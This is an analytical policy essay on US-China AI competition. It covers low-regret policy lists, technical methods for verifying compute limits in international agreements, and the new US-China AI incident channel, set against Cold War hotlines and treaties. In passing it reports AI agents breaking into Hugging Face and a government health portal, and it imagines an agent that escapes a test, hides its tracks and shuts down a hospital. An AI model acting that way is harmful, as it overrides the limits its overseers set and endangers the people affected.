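Resilience may have value even without AGI or a war. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) considers a world where AI accidents and misuse persist, so a country's net gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the damage they cause. Jackson uses four intermediate scenarios, with different levels of damage, to argue that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge. This supports calling resilience low-regret better than the Cold War analogy does, because it also applies in futures with neither AGI nor a war.

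### Twenty-three low-regret steps

In IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined a narrower uncertainty, whether the US government should prepare to pace AI development, as the open letter with more than 1,300 signatures had asked. They found good evidence that AI systems are taking over more AI research, but much less evidence about how far this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

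They therefore looked for steps that a government could take before it settled the question. They set five criteria for a step:

- It targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely.
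- It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not set up a regulatory system that is open to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

The third criterion, the low-regret test, is looser than decision theorists' measure of regret because it doesn't compare a step with the best alternative in each future.

The 23 recommendations fall into seven areas. Seven recommendations would extend the American lead through tighter export controls, defences against distillation and theft, more electricity, and easier construction of data centres. Six would develop verification technology. Three would improve the government's knowledge, including through at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI evaluation body. There are two recommendations each on transparency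 from AI companies, resilience to cyberattacks and pandemics, and international cooperation.

The remaining recommendation is that CAISI write guidelines for managing very rapid growth in AI capabilities. These would specify in advance what level of risk is unacceptable. If a company's automated research crossed that threshold, the government would consider how to move researchers and computing power into safety work, defences and practical applications. Institute for Progress researchers don't claim that present conditions justify such a shift, and they see most of the value in the planning itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar point about the whole list in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026). He thinks it would give governments, especially the United States, more options.

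The seven recommendations on the American lead fit the low-regret label least well. Fist and colleagues put that lead at about eight months and think policy could, in the best case, stretch it to more than two years. They argue that this would allow more time to manage the dangers and give Washington more leverage in negotiations. But in Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium, a clear lead made the leader readier to pause and the follower keener to race. A follower that expects to be two years behind may also have more reason to consider sabotage. The value of these seven steps therefore depends heavily on the kind of race, whereas better monitoring for new pathogens would be useful in every kind.

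### Where the lists agree

The table compares the three works that propose specific measures. A dash means that a measure is not among a work's main proposals.

| Measure | Sullivan and Feldman | Frelinger and Mueller | Fist and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience to attacks and disruption | Mainly in superintelligence worlds | Central | Two recommendations |
| Intelligence on rivals' AI | To track which world is arriving | A new intelligence centre | Two recommendations |
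| Managing the risks of AI systems | Most worlds | – | Guidelines with risk thresholds |
| Chips, data centres and energy | Most worlds | – | Several recommendations |
| Talks with China about AI risk | Mainly Worlds One and Three | – | One recommendation |
| Wider use of AI | Most worlds | – | A criterion for every step |
| Robotics and advanced manufacturing | Most worlds | – | – |
| Countering a rival's military AI | – | Central | – |
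| Verification technology | – | – | Six recommendations |
| Disclosure by AI companies | – | – | Two recommendations |

Resilience and better intelligence are the only measures in all three columns. Three of RAND's six strategies aim for technology leadership, adoption at home and domestic safety, which also correspond to rows in the table. Sources that list the same measure can still disagree about it. Sullivan and Feldman think export controls are less valuable when copying is easy, while Fist and colleagues recommend tightening them regardless.

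Agreement among these authors is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent tests, because they all work on American policy and IFP relies on RAND for its cost estimates and guidelines on secure data centres. Agreement is also easier when the goals are very general. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) names two prerequisites for benefiting from AI that few people in any camp would oppose: conditions in which humans keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and a security system that keeps rivals stable enough to create those conditions. The paper presents these as a starting point for more concrete strategies, where the disagreements will return.

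A measure that appears only once may still be good. Sullivan and Feldman describe an agreement on mutual restraint in World One as fragile, partly because each side would struggle to verify it. World One is their main example of a world to hedge against, so their reasoning gives some support to verification research, even though they don't propose it.

### The cost of being wrong

A step is low-regret only if it costs little in the future where nobody needs it, so the argument for it should include that cost. IFP gives some of these costs. Besides the $84 million for CAISI, it recommends $80 million a year for an early-warning system for pathogens. It also cites RAND's estimates for a highly secure data centre, which are $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a full-scale version.

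At these prices, a government needs only a rough idea of the odds. Suppose that spending $80 million could prevent damage of $80 billion (an invented figure). The spending would pay for itself if the chance of its being needed were above one in a thousand. For a $20 billion programme with the same benefit, the chance would have to be above one in four, so the government would need a better estimate of the odds.

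Some of IFP's proposals are larger. Its fund for the electricity grid, which data-centre developers would pay into, could mobilise $15–25 billion over five years. The fund includes an insurance pool to protect electricity customers if a promised data centre is never built, so IFP has planned for a future in which this step is wasted. Most of its other recommendations have neither a cost estimate nor a plan of this kind. Rideout also lacks a cost estimate, which makes it hard to settle a disagreement about how expensive it would be. The anonymous critique quotes the RAND paper as calling Rideout a "relatively low-cost strategy", then objects that spare capacity, dispersed facilities, hardened infrastructure and new agencies could be expensive and could slow innovation.

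Policy measures can take up legislative time as well as money. Eight of IFP's 23 recommendations call on Congress to act, and a step that looks inexpensive on its own may keep Congress from taking up another. None of the three lists ranks its measures for a government that can carry out only a few.

Fist and colleagues have a good answer for part of their list, since pathogen monitoring would help in a natural pandemic and better cybersecurity is already worth having. They also argue that failing to prepare could itself do harm, because a frightened public might demand crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. Sullivan and Feldman would probably answer that their matrix is a tool for exposing hidden assumptions, which policymakers should redraw as they learn more. All of them could rightly add that a computer model would give false precision, since nobody understands superintelligence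 as well as hydrologists understand an aquifer. But even a crude model could show which combinations of assumptions make a supposedly low-regret step go wrong, and these are easy to miss when eight worlds are described in prose.

RAND has tried another kind of test in its "Day After AGI" exercises. A simulated national security adviser leads participants' discussion of an acute national crisis that is also a sign of where AI may be heading (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). A second *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which a simulated committee of senior officials recommends a response. Such exercises can reveal how people might react under pressure, which a matrix cannot, but they don't show whether the chosen response would have worked.

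All of the lists also define success from Washington's point of view. Sullivan and Feldman count lasting advantages over China as part of success, so a measure could do well in all eight worlds by their standard and still provoke Beijing. Sullivan answered this concern on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describing the Biden administration's approach as "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to prevent conflict. He thinks the approach worked and could still work once AI is very powerful. Fist and colleagues likewise note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear non-proliferation while competing elsewhere. But by the later Cold War the superpowers were roughly equal in nuclear arms, whereas IFP's plan would have China negotiate while the United States tried to pull two years ahead. This might make Beijing keener to reach a deal, or it might lead Beijing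 to try to catch up first.

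## Research on verifying AI agreements

An agreement on AI would be worth little to Washington or Beijing if neither could tell whether the other was keeping it, and verification is meant to let them check. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) cite Vice President Vance's answer to an interviewer who asked about pausing dangerous AI development, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

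Funding research on verification is a much smaller step than deploying verification. Research produces designs, prototypes and tests, while deployment puts devices and inspectors into real data centres to check compliance with an agreement. A government can fund the research without committing itself to inspectors or a treaty, so supporters treat it as an option, paying a modest amount now for the ability to act later.

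Even a government that wanted to win the race might fund research on verification. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines the US government taking direct control of AGI development. She thinks the project's leaders should be able to abandon the race if evidence showed that they could not build AGI safely, and that the project should therefore include a team working on verification. If she is right, the research is worth funding in nearly every kind of race. Her argument depends on how verification would work, how long it would take to build, and whether it could backfire.

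### How inspectors could check a limit on training runs

A simple rule would be to ban undeclared training runs above a compute threshold. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, examines a version in which the United States and China would each declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. The threshold would be a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

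*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the developer says it is, that it follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. The whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because anyone who cheats will choose the part that is easiest to get around.

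Each state would first register its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, check a random sample of chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this is technically possible today if governments grant access. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines those factories need.

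Chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. The chip would sign the reply with a secret key stored inside it, a process called attestation. Anyone who extracted the key could use another machine to answer in the chip's place.

The next step is to find out what the chips are doing. A data-centre operator would log every job and save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick a few stretches of the run at random, repeat them in a data centre that both sides trust, and check whether the results match the saved copies. This takes far less computing than the original run.

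Random checks can expose an operator who falsifies only a small fraction of its records. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand. If the operator falsifies only one in ten thousand, the chance falls to 27 percent.

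Inspectors would then add up the work they had confirmed. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 20 million and a forbidden run needs five million, the remaining 1.6 million are too few to hide one. But four such sites working together would have 6.4 million unaccounted for, which is enough. The declared totals can also mislead. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations might have used 1.5 × 10^25. A cheat could claim that secret work was repeated calculation.

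A cruder method is to limit the links between chips. When thousands of chips train a large model together, they constantly exchange large updates, but a small group of chips can answer text questions while sending very little data outside the group. Inspectors could require operators to arrange chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. They would not need to see any code. However, the limits might prevent the chips from generating images or video, and better methods of training across slow connections could make the limits ineffective.

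Secure hardware would let inspectors check more closely what a chip is doing. One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a guard processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. The guard processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job, or block forbidden work. Nvidia's H100 chips already have some features for secure computing, but it is unclear whether these would withstand an attack by a state with physical access.

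Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that sits where a data centre connects to the outside world. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, for everything that goes in or out. Inspectors receive only the hashes, but they can later challenge the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where software checks the data without showing them to the inspectors. Optical splitters let the operator confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, so neither party has to trust the other's processors. The device wouldn't stop a secret training run, but would make it hard to send the results out through the monitored cables.

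Inspectors can also learn from people. Staff might report a violation or contradict each other in interviews, and intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people a violator has to involve and how loyal those people are.

Baker and colleagues group all these methods into six layers: security features in chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six at once to cheat undetected.

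### How ready the tools are

Two rival states could not yet rely on most of these tools. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. The table combines his assessment of metering, in which a chip counts its own operations, with estimates from Scher and Thiergart and from Baker and colleagues.

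| Tool | Time needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Under a year | Chips that states hide before the count |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little preparation | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Slow links between groups of chips | 1–2 years | Better training over slow connections |
| Location reports from chips | 2–4 years | Theft of a chip's secret key |
| Re-running declared work | 1–5 years | Needs a trusted data centre, which could take 1–6 years |
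| Guard processors (FlexHEG) | 2–5 years | Both sides must trust the design |
| Metering inside chips | 1.5–4 years, then 4 more to spread | No working prototype |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume the kind of political will that the United States had after the September 11 attacks. They wrote in November 2024, but later papers still describe more designs than tested systems. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field still needed, among other things, funding, pilot programmes and attempts by experts to defeat the tools. The hashing device of June 2026 was also a design, although Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost only about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

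Detecting hidden data centres is the hardest problem in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot a site that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment. One image classifier found every such site in its test but missed all the smaller ones, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. If a state is actively hiding its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

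How much this matters depends on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals whose strict limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40 percent of that. At this rate, the container with 100 chips could break the lowest limit in under ten months. Breaking the highest limit in the same time would take 100,000 chips. Inspectors therefore have a reasonable chance of enforcing a high threshold, but enforcing a low one would depend heavily on whistleblowers and spies.

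### What the option is worth

The value of the research depends on its cost, how many years it saves and how likely governments are to want an agreement. Suppose a research programme costs $300 million and has a 50 percent chance of producing tools that work. If it succeeds, an agreement can start four years earlier. Each of those years is worth $10 billion, but there is only a 10 percent chance that governments will ever want an agreement. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 × $10 billion, or $2 billion, which leaves $1.7 billion after the cost. The programme would break even if the chance of an agreement were 1.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who thinks an agreement is unlikely could still support the research.

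The four years are the least certain assumption. Finished designs for on-chip metering would save up to four years of development, but new chips would still take four years to spread, which could be too late in a fast-moving race. Tools that can be added to existing chips save more useful time, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that guard processors of this kind would take one to three years. They also list tracking chips and their supply chain as work that has to start early, and this goes beyond research. A government that funds only laboratory work may therefore be less able to verify an agreement than it expects.

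The calculation also leaves out the harm a bad tool could do. Suppose that, if governments want an agreement, there is a 10 percent chance that the research has produced a tool that only seems to work. One side might then hold back while the other cheats. The overall chance of this is 1 percent, so a loss of $170 billion would cancel the $1.7 billion gain. In a decisive-prize race, the loss could be far larger.

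Governments can decline to use the option that verification research gives them, but the option is safe only if they can tell whether the verification tools work. The programme therefore needs to pay skilled attackers to try to defeat the tools. If these tests cut the chance of a deceptive failure from 10 percent to 1 percent, the loss from such a failure would have to reach $1.7 trillion, rather than $170 billion, to cancel the programme's gain.

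The research could also be useful without any international agreement. Secure chips protect companies against theft, and domestic regulators could use many of the same tools. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could replace some blanket bans on chip exports with checks on how buyers use the chips, which might allow American companies to sell more.

### How the value changes with the race

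Working verification changes a race by giving each side time to respond to cheating. Suppose each side has a chance d of detecting a racing rival in time to race too, in which case both get a payoff of 1. As before, q is the chance that the rival initially holds back. With the payoffs used earlier, holding back is worth 3q + d(1 − q) in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Racing is worth 1 + q(1 − d) in the stag hunt and 1 + 3q(1 − d) in the prisoner's dilemma.

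In the stag hunt, holding back is the better choice if q is above (1 − d)/2. If d is 0.9, q only has to be above 5 percent, compared with 50 percent without verification. In the prisoner's dilemma, q has to be above (1 − d)/(2d). No value of q is high enough if d is below one third, but if d is 0.9, q only has to be above about 6 percent. Verification can therefore end even a prisoner's dilemma, if it catches cheating in time and both sides are ready to respond.

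Only deployed verification raises d. Research shortens the time it would take to raise d, so research and deployment have different effects in each kind of race.

| Race structure | Research | Deployed verification |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive prize | A useful hedge | Valuable, but the leader may refuse it |
| Shared hazard | High value | The strongest case |
| Misperceived | Useful but slow | Could end the race |
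| Fast-copy | Low value | Misses copies and small models |
| Sabotage-prone | Useful if it finds discreet methods | Reassures, but may reveal targets |

Verification is most useful in a shared-hazard race, particularly in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where joint restraint depends on detecting a breach quickly. Frontier training runs take months, so even a check that takes several weeks could leave time to respond. If the hazard is too low for anyone to want an agreement, verification research will be wasted unless it has another use.

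In a misperceived race, one side has a wrong belief that needs correcting now. A five-year research programme is too slow to do that, although doing the research jointly might show some willingness to hold back. Inspections and interviews would be faster.

The leader in a decisive-prize race has less reason to accept monitoring. As War on the Rocks points out, early warning weakens the leader's advantage, which is why the follower would welcome it. But a deal may still be possible. In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, two evenly matched states competing for the whole prize score 0.5 each if both pause and at most 0.425 if both race. They would gain from a verified pause even when fear of catastrophe is too weak to stop them racing without one, although the model probably makes a moratorium look better than it is. Verification research also gives a leader a fallback if it later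 discovers, as Hastings-Woodhouse fears, that it can't build AGI safely.

The case for this research is weakest in a fast-copy contest, where competitors can quickly copy each other's capabilities. Baker and colleagues cover methods for verifying work that uses thousands of chips for months. These methods could miss a small model that copies a dangerous capability from a larger one, and an agreement would have to include many more countries and companies. Checks on exported chips would still have some value.

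Verification could reduce tension in a race prone to sabotage by letting the follower see that the leader has slowed down. But an attacker could also use a register of chips to find targets. Scher and Thiergart suggest gathering chips in a small number of sites because this makes them easier to monitor, though it also makes them easier to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy would instead make the industry able to survive an attack. Research might ease this conflict. If chips could reliably prove that they were following the rules, inspectors might not need to know where they were.

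### Secrets, falling thresholds and distrust

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. More inspections meant more assurance but also more chances to spy. The two sides also disagreed on other issues, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

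AI could worsen the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets. Records that show whether a laboratory is obeying a limit may also reveal how often it runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are and how quickly its country could mobilise more computing power. According to War on the Rocks, better analysis will detect more violations but also extract more secrets, including from old records that a rival has kept. Governments may respond by sharing less, and opponents of the agreement can use the resulting uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks.

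The best reply is to design systems that can't collect the secrets, and to let each side check what leaves its own facilities. Cankaya and colleagues try to do this with hashes and optical splitters. According to War on the Rocks, it is unproven that such a system would work against a state. For example, the number of hashes could still suggest how busy a data centre was. This is a serious objection to deploying verification too early, but also a reason to do the research. If seismologists in 1963 had been better at telling earthquakes from nuclear tests, three inspections might have been enough.

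Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, which makes verification harder. If the amount needed for a dangerous capability halved every year, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have to fall to 10^24 in a little over three years. Many more groups could then break the rule, using smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, while tracking new chips and watching known sites would remain manageable for longer. If tracking works, inspectors only have to search for chips that states hid before the agreement began, and these will age. Tracking is therefore a better answer to this problem if it starts soon, but it doesn't help if a small stock of old chips eventually becomes enough to train a dangerous model.

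Published research on verification may also help people who want to cheat, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges. Researchers can keep some details of their attacks on verification tools private, but rivals will not trust a system whose weaknesses only one side knows. Joint tests would deal with this problem better than secret ones, though each side would learn something about how the other attacks secure hardware.

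Finally, China might not trust verification that depends on American chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the main problems with on-chip methods, and Ansari lists sovereignty among the main threats to governing AI through hardware. China would have reason to worry, because hardware that can measure a chip's work might also be able to shut the chip down, and several published proposals include kill switches. The United States would have similar doubts about Chinese chips.

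Separate devices that both sides can inspect would help, as would a requirement that several parties approve any shutdown. Ansari also suggests that it is more realistic to require that tampering leave evidence than to require tamper-proof hardware. Nuclear inspectors work in roughly the same way. Scher and Thiergart think export controls can make verification easier by keeping AI chips in fewer countries, but warn that extending the controls could also speed up China's own chip production. Tools built into American chips would then cover a shrinking share of the chips an agreement needed to control.

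## Crisis channels and the Cold War record

Two governments can open a line for urgent questions much faster than they can build a verification system, and neither has to let the other into its data centres. Such a line is a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that reduces misreading between rivals without limiting what either may build. Governments accept these measures easily because they give up so little, which is also the best reason to doubt that the measures achieve much.

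### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) escapes from a test at an American company and shuts down a hospital's computers in Shanghai. Chinese officials don't know whether this is an accident or an attack. Six things have to go right before a crisis channel can help them decide not to retaliate.

| Link | What has to happen | How it can fail |
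|---|---|---|
| Event | Someone traces the agent to the company | The agent has hidden its tracks |
| Threshold | Washington judges the event serious enough to report | The company hasn't told Washington, or the two sides define "serious" differently |
| Message | The notice reaches the officials handling the emergency | It stops at the wrong desk |
| Authentication | Beijing confirms who sent the notice | The notice is forged, or genuine but untrue |
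| Reply | Someone with authority answers | Nobody may speak until the leaders have met |
| Decision | Chinese leaders accept the explanation | The evidence doesn't convince them |

If each of the six links holds 90 percent of the time, the chain holds 53 percent of the time (0.9^6). If five links are that good but officials answer only 30 percent of the time, the chain holds 18 percent of the time, and better equipment will hardly improve that. Failures will also tend to occur together, because the hostility that keeps officials from answering also makes them less willing to believe what they hear.

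A notice can fail to reach the right people even when both governments mean well. Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who saw what looked like a missile from a submarine. The day after the launch, President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

Authentication proves who sent a message, but it doesn't show that the message is true. Suppose Beijing puts the chance that the hospital was attacked deliberately at 40 percent. It expects Washington to report a real accident 90 percent of the time and to falsely claim an accident after 60 percent of attacks. A message claiming an accident lowers Beijing's estimate only to 31 percent. Now suppose Washington also sends the agent's records and proof that the company has shut the agent down. If Washington could provide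 this evidence after 70 percent of accidents but fake it after only 5 percent of attacks, Beijing's estimate falls below 5 percent.

Under the first set of assumptions, silence raises Beijing's estimate of the chance that an incident was an attack from 40 percent to 73 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a drawback of having a channel. Beijing would learn little from silence if there were no channel, because it wouldn't expect a message. Once a channel exists, a company that is slow to tell its own government about an accident can make the accident look like an attack.

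### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and President Xi agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to make the talks formal and to include what Bessent called an "incident line", as reported in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

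Both governments announced the result at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 25 September. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), sets up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange in November. The difference in names is probably harmless, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Each text establishes the incident channel in a single sentence without explaining how it will work.

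The Chinese list also records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. An AI agent that got into a military network could fall under either arrangement, so officials will have to decide in advance which line to use.

On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstanding and expected an exchange of methods for testing models. Trump had welcomed the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

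The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always stay under human control. According to the Chinese account, there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

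A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed, more specifically, that neither country would start a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. In November 2024, the White House had put a much narrower position in writing, that Presidents Biden and Xi wanted humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

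The talks have already survived one dispute. The tighter American rules on renting advanced chips came out on 16 November, and three days later in Shenzhen both sides still endorsed cooperation on AI. The next round is set for 27 November. However, United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report on that round, says that officials were preparing it through the channels used for trade talks. This gives the dialogue two powerful sponsors, Bessent and He, but a breakdown over tariffs or chips could interrupt it for reasons unrelated to AI.

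### Triggers, agencies and content

Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's described any rules for the channel, so it is still unclear what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

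Incidents in 2026 show how much these triggers differ. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, the breach would have met Triolo's test but probably failed Chan's unless it disrupted care. A low threshold could overwhelm officials with trivial notices, while a high one would leave the line almost unused and its staff out of practice.

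The governments also have to choose who will staff each end of the channel. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers this and the meaning of "incident" the real questions. Bessent and He can negotiate a channel, but a finance ministry is badly placed to investigate a runaway agent. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new bodies. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, so some notices would need a second route that bypasses the technical staff.

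Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, raises similar concerns in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on the November agenda. It wants the two sides first to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It then asks which events each side must report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. A penalty for failing to report would make the channel much more demanding than most Cold War channels. It could also backfire, because a government that learned of an incident late might say nothing rather than admit it had missed the deadline.

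### How the Cold War measures worked

The United States and the Soviet Union built several such arrangements, and their history is the best available evidence on whether a channel can survive bad relations between the countries that use it.

The first crisis channel was the hotline, a direct teletype link between the Pentagon and Moscow that the United States and the Soviet Union installed in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, Washington had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and translate one long letter from Nikita Khrushchev. The two countries chose text because leaders speaking through interpreters could misunderstand each other or answer in haste. Operators tested the link every hour.

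American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it. He told Moscow at once where they were going and why, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flight for an attack on Egypt. Premier Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt's president. Two days later, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting.

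The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 addressed the more routine danger of American and Soviet warships shadowing each other at close range. Ships sometimes collided, and crews practised attacks by pointing guns at the other side. The agreement required captains to keep clear of formations and use warning signals, and it banned simulated attacks. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. In 1985, the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. This decline is fairly good evidence that the agreement had an effect, because the Soviet navy was at sea more during the 1970s, although warmer relations in the early years may explain part of the decline.

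The agreement was limited because it had been written for the high seas. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in a part of the Black Sea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own waters. Rules for AI incidents could fail in the same way if an accident involved a system that only one government thought the rules covered.

In the Stockholm agreement of 1986, thirty-five states in Europe and North America promised 42 days' notice of any army exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and gave up the right to refuse inspections. American inspectors watched a Soviet exercise near Minsk the following summer, which would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier. The Vienna Documents later lowered the thresholds and added annual exchanges of data.

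In 1987, the superpowers also agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. They opened the next year and are staffed around the clock, mainly to exchange routine notices such as warnings of missile tests. Under the New START arms treaty alone, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices. In 2013, they agreed to use the same link for dangerous cyber incidents, which makes it the closest precedent for an AI channel. The Obama administration used it on 31 October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. The warning reached the right people quickly, but it was unlikely to end a campaign that Russia denied running.

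President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies in 1955, but governments did not sign the treaty until 1992. The treaty lets members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's territory. Members made more than 1,500 flights in its first two decades of operation.

### Which agreements lasted

The table shows how these measures fared in the worst periods, along with three treaties that limited forces. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, and New START capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 a side. A dash means the agreement did not yet exist. Only the hotline, the naval agreement and the ABM Treaty existed during the détente of the 1970s, and all three remained intact through it.

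| Agreement | Freeze of the early 1980s | Soviet collapse, 1991 | Since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Improved in 1984 | Survived | Exists, but little used |
| Incidents at Sea (1972) | Survived | Survived | In force, with some dangerous passes |
| Stockholm notifications (1986) | – | Expanded | Russia has largely stopped taking part |
| Risk Reduction Centers (1987) | – | Survived | Open, with less traffic |
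| Open Skies (1992) | – | – | United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Survived | Survived | United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | – | Survived | Ended in 2019 |
| New START (2010) | – | – | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 |

Three of the five confidence-building measures still operate between Washington and Moscow, but none of the caps do. The events of 2023 offer a closer comparison because they involve the same two governments at the same moment. When Russia suspended New START, it ended the treaty's inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep giving notice of missile launches, a less demanding measure, under a separate 1988 agreement. Russia also said it would stay below the treaty's limits, so the cap didn't disappear as completely as the inspections and data exchanges did.

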